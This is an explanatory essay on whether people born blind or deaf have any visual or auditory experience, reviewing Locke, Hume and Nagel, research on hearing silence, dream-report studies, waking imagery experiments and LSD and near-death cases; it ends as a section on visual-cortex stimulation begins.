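# Whether a sense missing from birth is also missing from consciousness: the evidence from people born blind or deaf

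## What would it mean for a sense to be absent from consciousness?

Philosophers have been interested in people born blind or deaf since the seventeenth century, because such cases seem to offer a natural test of where the contents of the mind come from. If everything a person can imagine or think about first came in through the senses, someone born without a sense should lack whatever it would have supplied. A person born blind would have no colours in their thoughts or dreams, and a person born deaf would have no tones. Psychologists and neuroscientists have since studied the question by collecting dream reports, stimulating the part of the brain that normally processes sight, building devices that turn camera images into touch or sound, and following patients to whom surgeons have given sight for the first time.

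A person born blind may know a great deal about colour, and may feel with the hands the same cube, in the same place, that a sighted person sees. Neither fact settles whether anything in that person's experience is like seeing. In philosophy, the phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like for the person who has it. The content of a perception is what it represents about the world, for example that there is a cube to the left. Two people can be alike in knowledge, content or character and differ in another of the three. Many disagreements about people born blind or deaf arise because one side treats evidence about what they know as evidence about what they experience.

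### Black, and nothing at all

Sighted people often ask whether someone born blind sees black, and as far as anyone can tell, the answer is no. A sighted person in an unlit cellar has a visual experience of darkness in front of them, which would change if somebody struck a match. The area behind their head doesn't look dark, because they have no visual experience of it at all. Seeing darkness is therefore different from having no visual experience. Nautilus makes the same point with a goose, a bird that can sense the Earth's magnetic field. If the goose asked a person what they sense in place of the field when they turn around, they would have to answer "nothing", meaning that they have no magnetic sensation, not even a dull one.

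First-hand accounts are consistent with this. In *Can Blind People See in Their Dreams?*, Cox, who has never been able to see, describes a waking and dreaming life made of sound, smell, touch and taste, with no dark field behind them. Paul Gabias, who went blind shortly after a premature birth, says in *How Do Blind People Picture Reality?* that he can picture a table all at once, with its height, depth, width and texture, but "It just has no color." This is hard for sighted readers to do, because the tables they imagine tend to have some color, even if only black against something paler. Cox's account is complicated by its mention of a "visual picture" of each acquaintance, which Cox builds from echoes, a handshake and other people's descriptions. This picture may be purely spatial, with size and position but nothing specific to sight. How far to trust visual words in such reports is a separate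 problem.

People who have lost their sight can be in a very different position. Sciencing's *What Do Totally Blind People See?* retells the case of Damon Rose, a BBC journalist who went blind as a child after surgery and has no perception of light. He still constantly experiences "bright, colourful, ever-changing" light, and he thinks his brain is making up for the pictures it no longer receives. Like Cox, Rose does not see black, but for the opposite reason. After consulting the ophthalmologist Dean Bok, Boing Boing (2009) reported that the black nothingness people commonly imagine is the rarest possibility, and that what a blind person sees depends on the cause and severity of the blindness.

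### How blind, how deaf, and since when

The severity of blindness matters because most people who count as blind can see something. In the United States, for instance, a person is legally blind if their better eye, with glasses, can read at 20 feet only what a normal eye can read at 200. Emory University's *Does a blind person view the world in complete darkness?* puts the totally blind at only about 18 percent of people with significant visual impairment. People with only light perception can tell day from night, or a window from a wall, but cannot make out shapes. They have had some visual experience, so a study that includes them is not limited to people without sight.

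Blindness varies in onset as well as severity. People born blind, or congenitally blind, have never had sight. Early blind people lost their sight in the first years of life, and late blind people lost it after years of seeing. Researchers disagree on where early ends and late begins. Some draw the line at a year or two and others well into childhood, so two studies of "early blind" participants may have tested people with rather different amounts of visual experience. Gabias strictly belongs with the early blind, although he probably remembers little from his few weeks of sight. The distinction matters even for people who remember nothing of seeing, because a year of ordinary sight shapes the developing brain.

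Deafness, like blindness, varies in degree and in when it began. Audiologists measure hearing loss by how many decibels louder than normal a sound must be before the person detects it, and they generally call the loss profound from around 80 or 90 decibels. Many people who are deaf from birth have some residual hearing, often for loud, low-pitched sounds, so a person described as "born deaf" may still have heard something. Researchers also ask whether deafness began before or after the child learned to speak, since a child who learned to talk by ear has had years of hearing.

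The cause of blindness also matters. West Texas A&M University's *Science Questions with Surprising Answers* (2020) divides seeing into three steps: the eye turns light into electrical impulses, the optic nerve carries them to the brain, and the brain turns them into visual sensations. A child born with dense cataracts, a clouding of the lens, in both eyes counts as born blind and never sees an outline, but the retinas work, and blurred light reaches them and sends impulses to the brain for years. A child born without eyes also counts as born blind, but that child's brain has never received a signal from a retina, not even the spontaneous bursts of activity that the retina produces in other mammals before they have seen any light. If the first child later reports something like a flash, or sees after an operation, past exposure to faint light may be part of the explanation, but it could not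 explain a flash reported by the second child.

West Texas A&M University concludes that people born blind can still experience visual sensations, because in most cases the damage is in the eye or the nerve and not in the brain. It offers no evidence for this, and the conclusion does not follow from the location of the damage. The university assumes that the visual parts of the brain, after decades without visual input, keep the function they would have had, which is one of the main points in dispute.

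### Whether silence is something one hears

Hearing people tend to picture deafness as silence, much as sighted people picture blindness as darkness. The comparison is complicated by a disagreement among philosophers about whether anybody hears silence. Phillips's *Hearing and Hallucinating Silence* sets out the traditional view through Brian O'Shaughnessy, who holds that we see darkness but do not hear silence. On this view, a person who claims to hear silence has no auditory experience, and knows from that lack that nothing is making a noise.

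Roy Sorensen disagrees, and Phillips retells Sorensen's example of Audrey, who has lived all her life amid noise and builds a soundproof chamber to find out what silence is like. She seems to learn something when she steps inside, and Sorensen concludes that silence is something we really hear. He also holds that no one can tell by introspection whether the world has gone quiet or their ears have failed. A shell-shocked soldier who wakes and hears nothing, for example, may wonder which has happened. Phillips argues that these two claims are hard to reconcile. Suppose that Audrey experiences silence in the chamber, and that being in a state one cannot tell apart from that experience is enough for having an experience of the same kind. Sudden deafness would put her in such a state, so she would hallucinate silence if she went deaf. The profoundly deaf would then be hallucinating silence all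 the time, which Phillips thinks is plainly false.

The last step rests on what Phillips says "we" are inclined to believe about deaf people, and he cites no deaf person's testimony for it. The argument also begins with someone who can hear. Once deafened, Audrey can compare her condition with being in the quiet chamber, which is why the two could seem the same to her. A person deaf from birth has never been in the chamber or the noise as a hearing person. Even if Sorensen were right about Audrey, a further argument would be needed to show that people born deaf live in silence.

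In *The perception of silence*, Goh, Phillips and Firestone (2023) tested the dispute about hearing people experimentally. They adapted illusions in which sounds distort the sense of time, replacing the sounds with silences. In one such illusion, a continuous tone seems to last longer than two short tones that together fill the same interval, which psychologists take as a sign that the auditory system has divided its input into events. Participants, all recruited online, listened through headphones to a busy restaurant, a market, a playground, a train or white noise for several minutes. The noise then stopped, either once or twice with a brief resumption in between. When the two sequences were equally long, people judged the single silence to be longer in 66 percent of trials, the same figure as in the original experiment with tones.

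Six more experiments extended the result and tested rival explanations. To check whether the noise that returned between two silences had simply distracted people, Goh and colleagues played a bird's chirp, matched to that noise in loudness and length, over one unbroken silence. People still reproduced the unbroken silence as longer than the divided one. In another illusion, two beeps inside a silence that interrupted the noise seemed further apart in time than two beeps in a room that had been quiet throughout. In the last experiment, a high organ note and a low engine rumble played together, and one of them dropped out four times. When the other sound dropped out the fifth time, its absence seemed to last longer than a fifth absence of the same sound. Goh and colleagues conclude that people hear silence and do not merely infer it. Some later work points the same way. In *The sound of silence*,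 an experiment on how irrelevant sounds become tied to the responses people make while hearing them, silence worked about as well as a tone.

These results are good evidence against O'Shaughnessy's view as a general account of hearing people, but they do not carry over to people who have never heard. All participants first had to pass a listening test, and nearly every silence that produced an illusion was a gap in surrounding noise. Goh and colleagues say they have not tested absolute silence, which may be impossible for a hearing person because of the noise of blood and breath.

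Phillips's own proposals suggest that perceiving silence requires the capacity to hear. *Hallucinating Silence*, a shorter paper, compares a pause to the hole in a doughnut, which one sees as a hole only while one can see the ring around it. Someone who has never heard a sound could not hear a pause in this way. His longer treatment adds the possibility of hearing silence with no sounds around it, either because auditory experience has a stretch of time within which sounds can be missing, or because one can go on listening when there is nothing to hear. Neither would let someone profoundly deaf from birth experience silence. Their case looks more like not seeing the region behind one's head than like seeing the darkness of a cellar. Someone who goes deaf at forty is harder to classify, since they may still strain to listen.

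### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Sight is absent from her consciousness" might mean only that she perceives nothing by sight now. It might mean that nothing visual occurs in her imagination, dreams or hallucinations. It might mean that she has no capacity for visual experience, so that no eye surgery or brain stimulation would ever produce any. Or it might mean that she has no concepts or knowledge of visual things.

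A person can perceive no light and still have light in their experience, as Damon Rose does all day long. A person can also lack visual imagery but have the capacity for visual experience. Suppose that a child with dense cataracts never has anything visual in dreams or imagination, and then begins to see when a surgeon removes the cataracts. The child had the capacity before the operation, despite having no visual imagery. Finally, a person can know about light and color without the capacity to experience them. If a child's eyes and the whole visual part of the brain had failed to form before birth, no treatment could help, but the child could still learn at school that blood is red, that orange lies between red and yellow, and that light travels faster than sound. Sighted people are in the same position with magnetic fields. As far as anyone knows, they have no capacity to feel them, yet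 physicists know a great deal about them.

A claim in this order does not always include those before it. A sighted newborn probably perceives colours without having any concept of colour, so a lack of concepts does not imply a lack of sight. But a person with no capacity for visual experience cannot have visual dreams, so evidence of visual dreams in someone born blind would count against both the strongest claim, that they lack this capacity, and the claim that they lack visual imagery. Evidence that the same person uses colour words correctly would not count against either claim.

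### From a missing sense to a missing idea

The traditional argument does not make these distinctions. Later writers often return to a story in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, from the end of the seventeenth century. In the Project Gutenberg text, a studious blind man has long tried to understand the names of light and colours, with the help of books and friends, and boasts one day that he now understands what scarlet signifies. When a friend asks him what it is, he says it is like the sound of a trumpet.

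Locke uses the story to support a theory of definition. He says that we define a word by using several others, each standing for a part of the idea. A simple idea, such as that of red, has no parts, so words cannot produce it in a mind that does not already have it. Explaining the physics does not help either, because the idea of what causes a sensation is different from the idea of the sensation itself. Locke says that telling a blind man that light consists of little globules striking the back of the eye gives him no more notion of light than telling him that fairies bat tennis balls against people's foreheads.

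Locke allows that the blind man can still know part of the visible world. Words can convey a complex idea to someone who already has its parts, and the blind man has felt shapes, so a statue can be explained to him but a picture cannot. In Locke's story, a sculptor and a painter ask a blind man to judge between their arts. He traces the statue's face with his hands and admires it. Then he runs his hand over the flat canvas while they tell him where the forehead and nose are. He gives the prize to the painter, reasoning that a surface on which others find features he cannot feel must be a divine piece of work. Philosophers call features that more than one sense can detect, such as shape and motion, common sensibles, and those that belong to a single sense, such as colour and pitch, proper sensibles. Locke's argument concerns only proper sensibles. His exchange with William Molyneux addresses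 whether a felt shape and a seen shape supply the same idea.

In "Of the Origin of our Ideas", the opening section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume divides the contents of the mind into impressions, which are sensations and feelings as they first strike us, and ideas, which are the faint images of them in thinking. He proposes a general law, the copy principle, that every simple idea copies an earlier simple impression. Part of his evidence is that the two always occur in matching pairs, with the impression first. He also says that in the minds of people "born blind or deaf", neither the impressions nor the corresponding ideas leave the least trace, and that nobody has an accurate idea of the taste of pineapple without having tasted one. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he adds the prediction that a person whose missing sense is restored will have no difficulty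 conceiving its objects.

Hume names no blind or deaf person whom he has questioned, and he presents as an observation something he could not have observed directly. His word "idea" is also ambiguous. If an idea is a faint image, the copy principle implies that people born blind have no visual imagery, which may well be true. If an idea is whatever lets a person think about something, the principle implies that people born blind cannot think about colours, which looks false. The University of Arkansas' *Critique of second argument for the thesis* raises the obvious objection that people born blind do say that blood is red and ripe lemons are yellow. A defender of Hume can consistently reply that they have the words and the facts without the idea. But if competent talk is not evidence of an idea, it is difficult to say what a person born blind could do that would count as evidence, and the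 principle begins to look untestable.

Hume described an exception to his maxim that every simple idea copies an earlier impression. He imagines a man who has been able to see for thirty years and has seen every colour except one shade of blue. If the man is shown all the other blues in order, from the deepest to the lightest, he will notice a gap where the missing shade should be. Hume thinks most people will agree that the man could supply the shade from his own imagination, which would give him a simple idea that doesn't copy any impression. Hume considers the case too unusual to justify changing the maxim.

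The exception has limited relevance to people born blind, because the man fills the gap using the neighbouring blues, and somebody who has never seen has no neighbouring shades to work from. But it raises the question of how little experience would be enough. If thirty years of seeing colours can enable someone to imagine one more shade, could a few months of seeing colour in infancy, or a lifetime of telling light from dark, enable someone to imagine anything they haven't seen? This is another reason to record how much each blind participant has ever seen.

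### Inaccessible from both sides

In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) argues that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. He also argues that humans can form only a schematic conception of what it is like to be a bat, because we can only imagine using material from our own experience. He adds that the difficulty also arises between people. The experience of someone deaf and blind from birth is not accessible to him, he says, and his own is presumably not accessible to that person.

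The remark applies in both directions, whereas Locke and Hume considered only one. A sighted person who puts on a blindfold does not learn what it is like to be born blind, because the blindfold gives darkness and leaves the memories and expectations of a sighted life in place. Nagel likewise denies that he could imagine a bat's experience by gradually subtracting parts of his own. If a sighted person and a person born blind cannot imagine each other's experience, that is no reason to doubt that the other's experience is rich and definite, and Nagel says that each can believe this of the other.

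Nagel also thought that comparing red to the sound of a trumpet was of little use, as anyone who has seen red and heard a trumpet will know. But he thought we could develop concepts that would explain to someone blind from birth something of what seeing is like. He expected the project to reach "a blank wall eventually", with the structure of visual experience easier to convey than the rest. Later philosophers posed a related puzzle, called the knowledge argument, about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any.

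### How anyone could tell

Three kinds of evidence bear on the experience of people born blind or deaf. The most direct is what they report, which comes closer to the character of the experience than anything a researcher can measure from outside, because only they have it. Yet people born blind learned words such as "see" and "bright" from sighted speakers, and may mean something else by them. Cox raises a deeper difficulty, and is not sure of recognising sight if it ever appeared in a dream. Late blind people can compare their present experience with what they used to see, but someone who has never seen cannot, so a sincere report of having no visual experience is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds.

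Researchers can also set a task and measure how well people do it. In the silence experiments, Goh and colleagues tested whether silence is audible by checking whether people make the same timing errors with silences as with sounds, rather than relying on anyone's opinion. Blind participants might be asked to recognise an object by touch or judge which of three colours is the odd one out. Performance on such tasks shows what information people have and how they organise it, so it bears on knowledge and perceptual content. Conclusions about phenomenal character require a further premise, that nobody could do the task in that way without a certain kind of experience, and this premise is usually the controversial part.

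The remaining kind of evidence comes from measurements of the brain. *The nature of consciousness in the visually deprived brain* (Kupers, Pietrini and colleagues, 2011) reviews brain scans of people blind from birth. Their primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the outer layer of the brain, had up to 25 percent less volume than in sighted people. However, in a comparison of 12 people born blind with 13 sighted people, the visual areas of the blind group used about 15 percent more glucose at rest. When blind participants handled everyday objects, areas that sighted people use to recognise things by sight responded with a distinct pattern for each category of object, and the patterns resembled those of sighted people doing the same.

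Such findings show where the brain is active and what distinctions its activity tracks. Kupers and colleagues ask what the subjective counterpart of activity in the visual cortex could be in someone who has never seen. They favour the explanation that the blind participants used extra glucose there because they were thinking, since other studies had found the same region active during language, attention and memory tasks. But a faint visual experience would also use glucose, and the scanner reading would be the same.

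## Do people born blind see in dreams, imagination or hallucination?

Sighted people have visual experiences every night with their eyes shut, so someone who has never seen might also have them while asleep, imagining something or on a drug. Hume's copy principle implies that they would not. Most of the evidence comes from dreams. Sighted people's dreams are overwhelmingly visual. About half also contain sounds, but two large studies found taste, smell or touch in fewer than one in a hundred.

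### Dreams without pictures

Berger, Olley and Oswald (1962) and Amadeo and Gomez (1966) woke blind people in sleep laboratories during REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, the stage from which sleepers most often recall vivid dreams, and asked what they had been dreaming. Kerr and Domhoff (2004), in *Do the Blind Literally "See" in Their Dreams?*, count both studies among the careful ones that found no visual imagery in the dreams of people blind from birth or infancy.

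In a 1982 laboratory study, Kerr, Foulkes and Schmidt examined the dreams of ten people aged 19 to 32. Four were born blind, two had lost their sight later and four were sighted. Over eight weeks, the researchers woke each person 16 times from REM sleep and 10 times from other stages. The participants rated their dreams on 22 scales, and the ratings of blind and sighted people differed little. Two of the people born blind had no sight at all, and their dreams had no visual content. The other two had some remaining sight and reported light or colour. The study was thorough, but its evidence about people with no sight at all comes from only two participants.

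*The Dreams of Blind Men and Women* (Hurovitz, Dunn and colleagues, 1999) analyses a larger sample of 372 dreams, which 15 blind adults recorded on bedside tape recorders over two months. Seven of the 15 were born blind, and six of those seven could not perceive any light. The researchers searched the transcripts by computer for words such as "see", "watch", "hear", "smell" and "touch". Two coders then read each word in context to decide whether the dreamer meant it literally, since "I hadn't seen him in years" doesn't describe seeing anything.

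Four of the six people with no light perception used 121 sensory words between them, none of them visual. The other two used four visual words, which the coders judged to be figures of speech. One, a 46-year-old man, dreamed of going to a maternity hospital and "seeing" his first grandchild. The other, a 52-year-old woman, dreamed that Thomas Jefferson took her and her husband, who is also blind, to "see" the plants in his garden and did not mind that they couldn't see. The seventh person born blind could perceive very bright light, and 24 percent of her sensory words were visual.

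For *The sensory construction of dreams and nightmare frequency* (2014), Meaidi and colleagues had 11 people born blind, 14 late blind people and 25 sighted people fill in a questionnaire after each dream for four weeks. It asked directly whether they had seen anything and, if so, whether it was in colour, so the researchers did not have to interpret stray words. According to National Geographic's *How the Blind Dream* (2014), every sighted participant reported a visual impression in at least one dream, and nobody who had been totally blind since birth did.

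The people born blind reported much more from their other senses than sighted people did. National Geographic gives 93 percent against 64 for hearing, 67 against 45 for touch, 40 against 15 for smell and 26 against 7 for taste. It describes these as shares of participants, but they are more likely to be shares of dreams, because no whole number of the eleven people born blind rounds to 26 or 40 percent.

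Otherwise, the dreams are about as emotional and as odd as everyone else's, apart from two differences that reflect the dreamers' daily lives. About a quarter of the dreams of people born blind were nightmares, compared with 6 percent for sighted people, and the nightmares included falling into manholes and losing a guide dog. Hurovitz and colleagues also found that something went wrong for the dreamer in about 60 percent of blind people's dreams of travelling from place to place, roughly twice the rate for sighted people. The dreams are full of places and objects, and only sight seems to be missing.

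### Sight lost in childhood

People who once saw often still see in their dreams, depending on when they lost their sight. In a 1975 book, the psychologist Donald Kirtley reviewed questionnaires and interviews dating back to the early nineteenth century. He found that most people who became blind after about age seven still had some visual imagery in their dreams, while those who became blind before about five seldom did. Those who became blind between these ages varied.

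There is no sharp age before which blindness rules out visual imagery. A 1928 study described some visual imagery in six schoolchildren who had lost their sight before five. One man in the 1999 study, totally blind since he was four, dreamed of sailing towards rocks that he could "see clearly", and of stepping off a bus and seeing mountains. Meaidi and colleagues put the limit at two and a half years.

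In the 2014 study, the longer late blind people had been without sight, the shorter, fainter and less colourful the visual parts of their dreams were. In the 1999 sample, a 27-year-old woman had been blind for 19 years, since she was eight, and 83 percent of the sensory words in her dream reports were visual. A 58-year-old woman who had been blind for 46 years used no visual words, although she had lost her sight later, at 12.

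Hume's principle does not predict all of this. A child who goes blind at three has had thousands of hours of visual impressions, yet as an adult is unlikely to have images that copy them. The dream researcher David Foulkes offers one explanation. He found that preschool children woken in the laboratory rarely report dreams, and that the few they report are bland and static. He concludes that the ability to form dream imagery develops between about four and seven, so a child who loses sight before then has no visual imagery to keep. Forgetting could also explain the pattern, since adults remember little from before that age. On either account, adults have visual imagery only if they saw for long enough, or at a late enough age, for it to last. People who have never seen are then the extreme case of a general trend, which makes their reports of having no visual imagery more credible, even though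 they come from so few people.

### Drawings, word counts and alpha waves

Bértolo, Paiva and colleagues (2003) challenged this picture in *Visual dream content, graphical representation and EEG alpha activity*. They recorded the brain waves of 10 people born blind and 9 sighted people at home over two consecutive nights, and woke them repeatedly to ask what they had dreamed. They scored the reports with a standard coding system that has a category for visual activities, and found no difference between the two groups in how much visual activity the dreams contained.

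Bértolo and colleagues also measured alpha waves, a rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles per second that arises mainly in the visual cortex and weakens when sighted people look at or visualise something. In both groups, the more visual activity the dream reports contained, the weaker the alpha waves were. Each participant also drew a scene from a dream and then a human figure, the sighted participants with their eyes closed. The dream scenes did not differ reliably between the groups. The human figures were scored on a 51-item scale, and the only difference was that blind people drew the ears more often. The researchers concluded that people born blind have visual content in their dreams.

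Kerr and Domhoff replied that none of the three results supports this. On the drawings, they cited John Kennedy's finding that blind people using raised lines can depict edges, depth and vantage points much as sighted people do. Kennedy attributes this to touch and sight picking up much of the same information about shape. A recognisable drawing therefore shows that the dreamer had an idea of the thing's shape, but not whether that idea included any colour or brightness.

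They objected that the coding system behind the word counts does not exclude metaphor. Blind people talk of watching television and taking a look at something, and when describing dreams they favour words like "visualise" for being aware of a whole scene without having to walk around and touch it. The lack of any difference between the groups is also evidence against Bértolo's reading. If the category measured visual experience, people who had never seen would have as much of it in dreams as people who had seen all their lives. It more plausibly measured something both groups have, such as attention to objects and places.

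Kerr and Domhoff argued that the "visual" cortex of blind people also responds to touch and sound, so reduced alpha waves there may reflect imagery of any kind. Bértolo replied that he had also scored other kinds of dream activity, and that visual activity correlated most strongly with alpha. But this correlation is with the dreamers' visual words, whose meaning is disputed. It suggests that blind people use visual words for dreams that engage this part of the brain, but it doesn't show what those dreams were like. A further difficulty comes from work cited in *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind* (2023), a systematic review of 41 studies. That work found that blind people have less alpha over this region than sighted people even when awake, so it has less room to fall.

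Bértolo (2005), in *Visual imagery without visual perception?*, defended the original conclusion, arguing that preserved spatial properties alone could hardly account for the variety of scenes and characters in the drawings. He also cited an experiment by Aleman and colleagues in which people born blind could mentally compare the outlines of objects and follow an imagined path through a grid, although they made more errors than sighted people on both tasks. But people can also learn outlines by touch, so the first task is not necessarily visual, even though it was called "pictorial".

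His most interesting evidence comes from a volunteer who said that he experienced visual images in dreams, but that whenever he told anyone, they replied that he had only felt things, not seen them. The man had become reluctant to mention it.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bértolo and colleagues called the dream images of blind people "virtual images" and described them as concepts that a person can draw. Kerr and Domhoff accept both descriptions and object only to the word "visual", which they reserve for imagery that resembles seeing with one's eyes. Readers who miss this can read too much into the 2003 result. For example, Vitali, Campus and colleagues (2022), in *The vision of dreams*, write that people born blind keep the ability to produce visual dreams. They then suggest that inborn body schemes or the combining of other senses might be responsible, but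 either could supply shape and position without colour.

### The same dreams, counted again

Kang, Bertani and colleagues (2023) made the most recent claim of visual dreaming, in *Mental Imagery in Dreams of Congenitally Blind People*. They compared 180 dreams by seven people born totally blind, taken from the online archive DreamBank, with 981 dreams by sighted people. They searched for words in seven categories and left out uses that were metaphorical or did not describe the dreamer's own sensations. The table gives the percentage of dreams containing at least one such word.

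| Words for | Dreamers born blind | Sighted dreamers |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 4.4 | 20.2 |
| Beauty or ugliness | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Brightness | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| Size | 19.3 | 18.8 |
| Sound | 37.0 | 12.3 |
| Touch | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Taste or smell | 12.7 | 1.3 |

Kang and colleagues treat the colour words, and the lack of a significant difference for brightness, as signs of something like visual imagery. Kerr and Domhoff's objection to word counts still applies, even though Kang's team removed the metaphors, because a person can use a colour word literally without any experience of colour. Kerr and Domhoff give the example of a blind person who includes stars in an imagined night because they know that stars look like small spots in the sky. Similarly, a dreamer may know that a tablecloth is white because tablecloths usually are.

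Some of the search words are barely visual. "Gold" and "silver" also name metals, "sunny" can describe warmth on the skin, and "dark" can mean the time of day.

The brightness result is weaker than it looks because it rests on about 14 dreams from people born blind. With so few, a real gap of eight percentage points would fit the data about as well as no gap. The statistical test also treats the 180 dreams as independent, although one man supplied 61 of them. The gap for colour is large, which points towards the traditional view. Size words, which describe something people can measure with their hands, were equally common in both groups.

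Six of the seven dreamers also took part in the 1999 study by Hurovitz and colleagues, judging by their matching age, education, occupation and number of dreams. These six account for 161 of the 180 dreams, and Hurovitz's team found no visual imagery in their dreams. That team searched for verbs such as "see" and the later one searched for adjectives such as "bright", so the two teams disagree mainly about how to interpret the same reports.

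The seventh dreamer, whose testimony is harder to dismiss, was an 18-year-old college student whom the dream researcher Calvin Hall interviewed in the 1940s. She dreamed of a white chiffon tablecloth and silver candelabras. When the interviewer asked whether somebody in the dream had told her that the cloth was white, she said no, she had "a visual impression of white", which she could describe only as "devoid of any darkness". She said this was unusual for her, and that she had no idea of dark and light when awake. But she added, "It may just be my conception of white, but there it was."

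She distinguished the impression from mere knowledge and from her ordinary life, and she volunteered the doubt herself, so she was not using a stock phrase. Yet her description relies on a contrast with darkness, which she said she had no idea of, and she knew silver as "like white only shiny", which anybody could learn from conversation. In the same interviews she described her imagery more plainly, saying she had a picture of a table because she knew what a table felt like. Her report is the best single piece of evidence for a visual dream in someone born blind, but it may describe a vivid thought about whiteness, and it seems impossible to tell which from the transcript.

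### Spatial imagery in waking life

Studies of waking imagery show more clearly what kind of imagery people born blind have. A classic test is mental rotation, in which people judge whether two shapes at different angles are the same. Sighted people usually take longer the further one shape has been turned, as if they were turning an image in the mind. People born blind can do the task with shapes they have touched, and they perform only slightly differently from sighted people on this and similar tasks.

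Such results may mean that people born blind have visual images after all, or that the task doesn't require them, even when sighted people use them. In 1983, Zimler and Keenan drew a similar lesson from memory experiments. People born blind remembered words for highly visible things, such as "sunset", better than other words, and they did as well as sighted people on words grouped by colour. Psychologists had supposed that words like "sunset" are easy to remember because people picture them. The results suggested that either sighted people's mental pictures were no more useful than blind people's abstract knowledge, or sighted people weren't using pictures.

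The strategies people describe suggest that they can do the task equally well with quite different imagery. In a pattern-recognition study by Vanlierde and Wanet-Defalque (2004), early blind, late blind and sighted people performed about equally well. All 27 sighted people and nine of the ten late blind people used a visual strategy, whereas nine of the ten early blind people used coordinates to keep track of positions on the grid. *Adults' spatial scaling of tactile maps* describes a similar tendency, with early blind people relying on words or movement and late blind people on visualisation.

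Small differences in performance also fit with imagery that draws on touch. In one experiment, sighted people remembered patterns more easily when they were symmetrical about a vertical line than about a horizontal one, but early blind people did not. In another, only sighted people drew a tilted panel shorter to show that it slanted away. The evidence about hidden objects is mixed. Zimler and Keenan found that blind people, like the sighted, remembered imagined objects less well when another object concealed them, but another 1983 study found that people born blind struggled to imagine concealed objects at all.

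Visual imagery in the ordinary sense has colour and brightness, and usually a point of view. Spatial imagery keeps shape, size, distance and arrangement without them. Gabias, for example, imagines a table that has every dimension but no colour. In *Missing images*, McCormick and Lange (2025) report an unresolved debate over whether people born blind represent objects in an abstract, language-like form or in an "analogical" form, which they describe as vision-like. Whether a representation is analogical and whether it is vision-like are separate questions, because a representation can preserve distances and angles, as a clay model does, without resembling anything seen. The results on rotation favour something of this kind over a list of facts.

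McCormick and Lange also compare people born blind with people who have aphantasia, who can see but have little or no voluntary visual imagery. People with aphantasia recall fewer details of their own past and relive it less. In a few small studies, blind people often needed more prompting to find a specific memory, but they generally relived it as vividly as sighted people did. If that holds up, the vividness of a remembered scene depends on being able to construct it from some sense, not necessarily sight.

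### Imagery set off by another sense

The philosopher Bence Nanay proposes that touch or hearing might produce visual imagery in blind people. He defines mental imagery as perceptual processing not directly triggered by input to the corresponding sense. For example, if you watch a familiar person talking on television with the sound off, your auditory system may begin to process the voice you would expect, which is auditory imagery triggered by sight. The definition doesn't require the imagery to be voluntary, or even conscious. Blind people's visual areas respond when they touch or hear things, and on Nanay's view these responses can count as visual imagery.

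The proposal is plausible for someone who went blind at 20. They have both seen and stroked many cats, so the feel of fur could call up the look of a cat through a learned association. A person born blind could not have learned that association. Any visual imagery that touch set off would have to come from connections that need no visual learning, and from a cortex that has kept its visual function without ever receiving visual input.

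Nanay's account does not show that either condition holds. It classifies imagery by the kind of processing involved, so it can be right to call what happens in a blind person's brain visual imagery even when the person experiences only the fur. This doesn't contradict Kerr and Domhoff, who reserve the term for an experience that is like seeing.

### Near death and LSD

Kenneth Ring and Sharon Cooper reported the boldest exceptions in 1997. They interviewed 31 blind and visually impaired people who had had a near-death or out-of-body experience, in which a person seems to leave the body, often during a medical crisis. Twenty-five claimed to have seen during the experience, including nine of the 14 who were early blind. They described seeing their own bodies, passing through a tunnel or dark space, and meeting a radiant light. Early blind interviewees said their dreams contained no such visual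 experiences.

The contrast with dreams supports the reports, because people who called any vivid experience "seeing" should have said it of their dreams too. But Ring and Cooper relied on people's memories of a single extraordinary event, often one that changed their lives. Anyone who has heard of near-death experiences, blind or sighted, would also expect tunnels and radiant lights. The interviewers could not compare the episode with any waking sight, and a person described as "early blind" may once have seen light. The interviews establish that some blind people sincerely describe such episodes in visual terms, but they are weak evidence that the episodes were visual.

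Hallucinogenic drugs offer a repeatable test, because LSD reliably gives sighted people visual hallucinations, even with their eyes closed. In 1963, Krill and colleagues gave it to totally blind volunteers. Some had visual hallucinations, but only those who already had visual experiences without the drug, as Damon Rose does. So LSD can cause visual hallucinations without a working eye, though it may do so only in people whose visual system already produces experiences of light.

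In a 2018 case report, Dell'Erba and colleagues described a man born blind who had taken LSD and other psychedelics. His hallucinations were vivid, and some blended sound with touch, but none was visual. One man cannot show what is possible for everyone born blind. Still, his case is stronger evidence than the absence of pictures in an ordinary dream, because he had taken a drug that produces visual experience in most sighted people.

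### Fluent words

Nearly all this evidence consists of verbal reports, in words learned from sighted people. Meaidi and colleagues remark that many of their blind participants described objects and scenes in such rich visual terms that a listener "began to doubt" whether they really lacked vision. Some of these people also reported on the questionnaire that they saw nothing in their dreams. They had learned visual words through a lifetime of conversation, so we should expect people born blind to use such words whether or not they have visual experiences.

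The same problem affects the negative findings. In the 1999 study, the coders took it literally when the man who had lost his sight at four said he could see the rocks, but took it as a figure of speech when the man born blind spoke of seeing his grandchild. Both readings are sensible, and the coders had the rest of each dream to go on, but knowing each man's history made one reading more natural than the other. Someone born blind who did see something in a dream would naturally use the word "see" to say so, and the coders might well have counted it as metaphor. The people Bértolo's volunteer told responded the same way.

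Direct questions, and comparisons that one person makes between two kinds of experience, are less open to this error than word counts. Kerr and Domhoff note that people born with a little sight consistently say that things look the same in their dreams as when they are awake, and no clearer. People who have never perceived light cannot make this comparison. In Live Science's *Do blind people 'see' images in their dreams?*, the neuroscientist Monica Gori says that she and colleagues are studying how blind people construct and experience dream images. *Investigating the impact of the years of blindness on sleep rhythms* (Vitali, Campus and colleagues, 2025) sets out her group's protocol, which relates the sensory content of dreams to sleep and to spatial ability. The study should provide more dream reports from people whose visual history is on record.

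## What do people born blind feel when the visual part of the brain is stimulated?

Dreams and drugs show what the brain of someone born blind produces by itself, but researchers can also stimulate the visual cortex from outside. When they do this to a sighted person, that person usually sees a phosphene, a flash or spot of light, although no light has entered the eye. If activity in the visual cortex were enough for visual experience, someone who has never seen should see a flash too. This is the most direct test, and it depends less than dream reports do on words borrowed from sighted people. A person born blind might not recognise a new sensation as light, but could easily tell it from a tingle on the tongue or from nothing at all.

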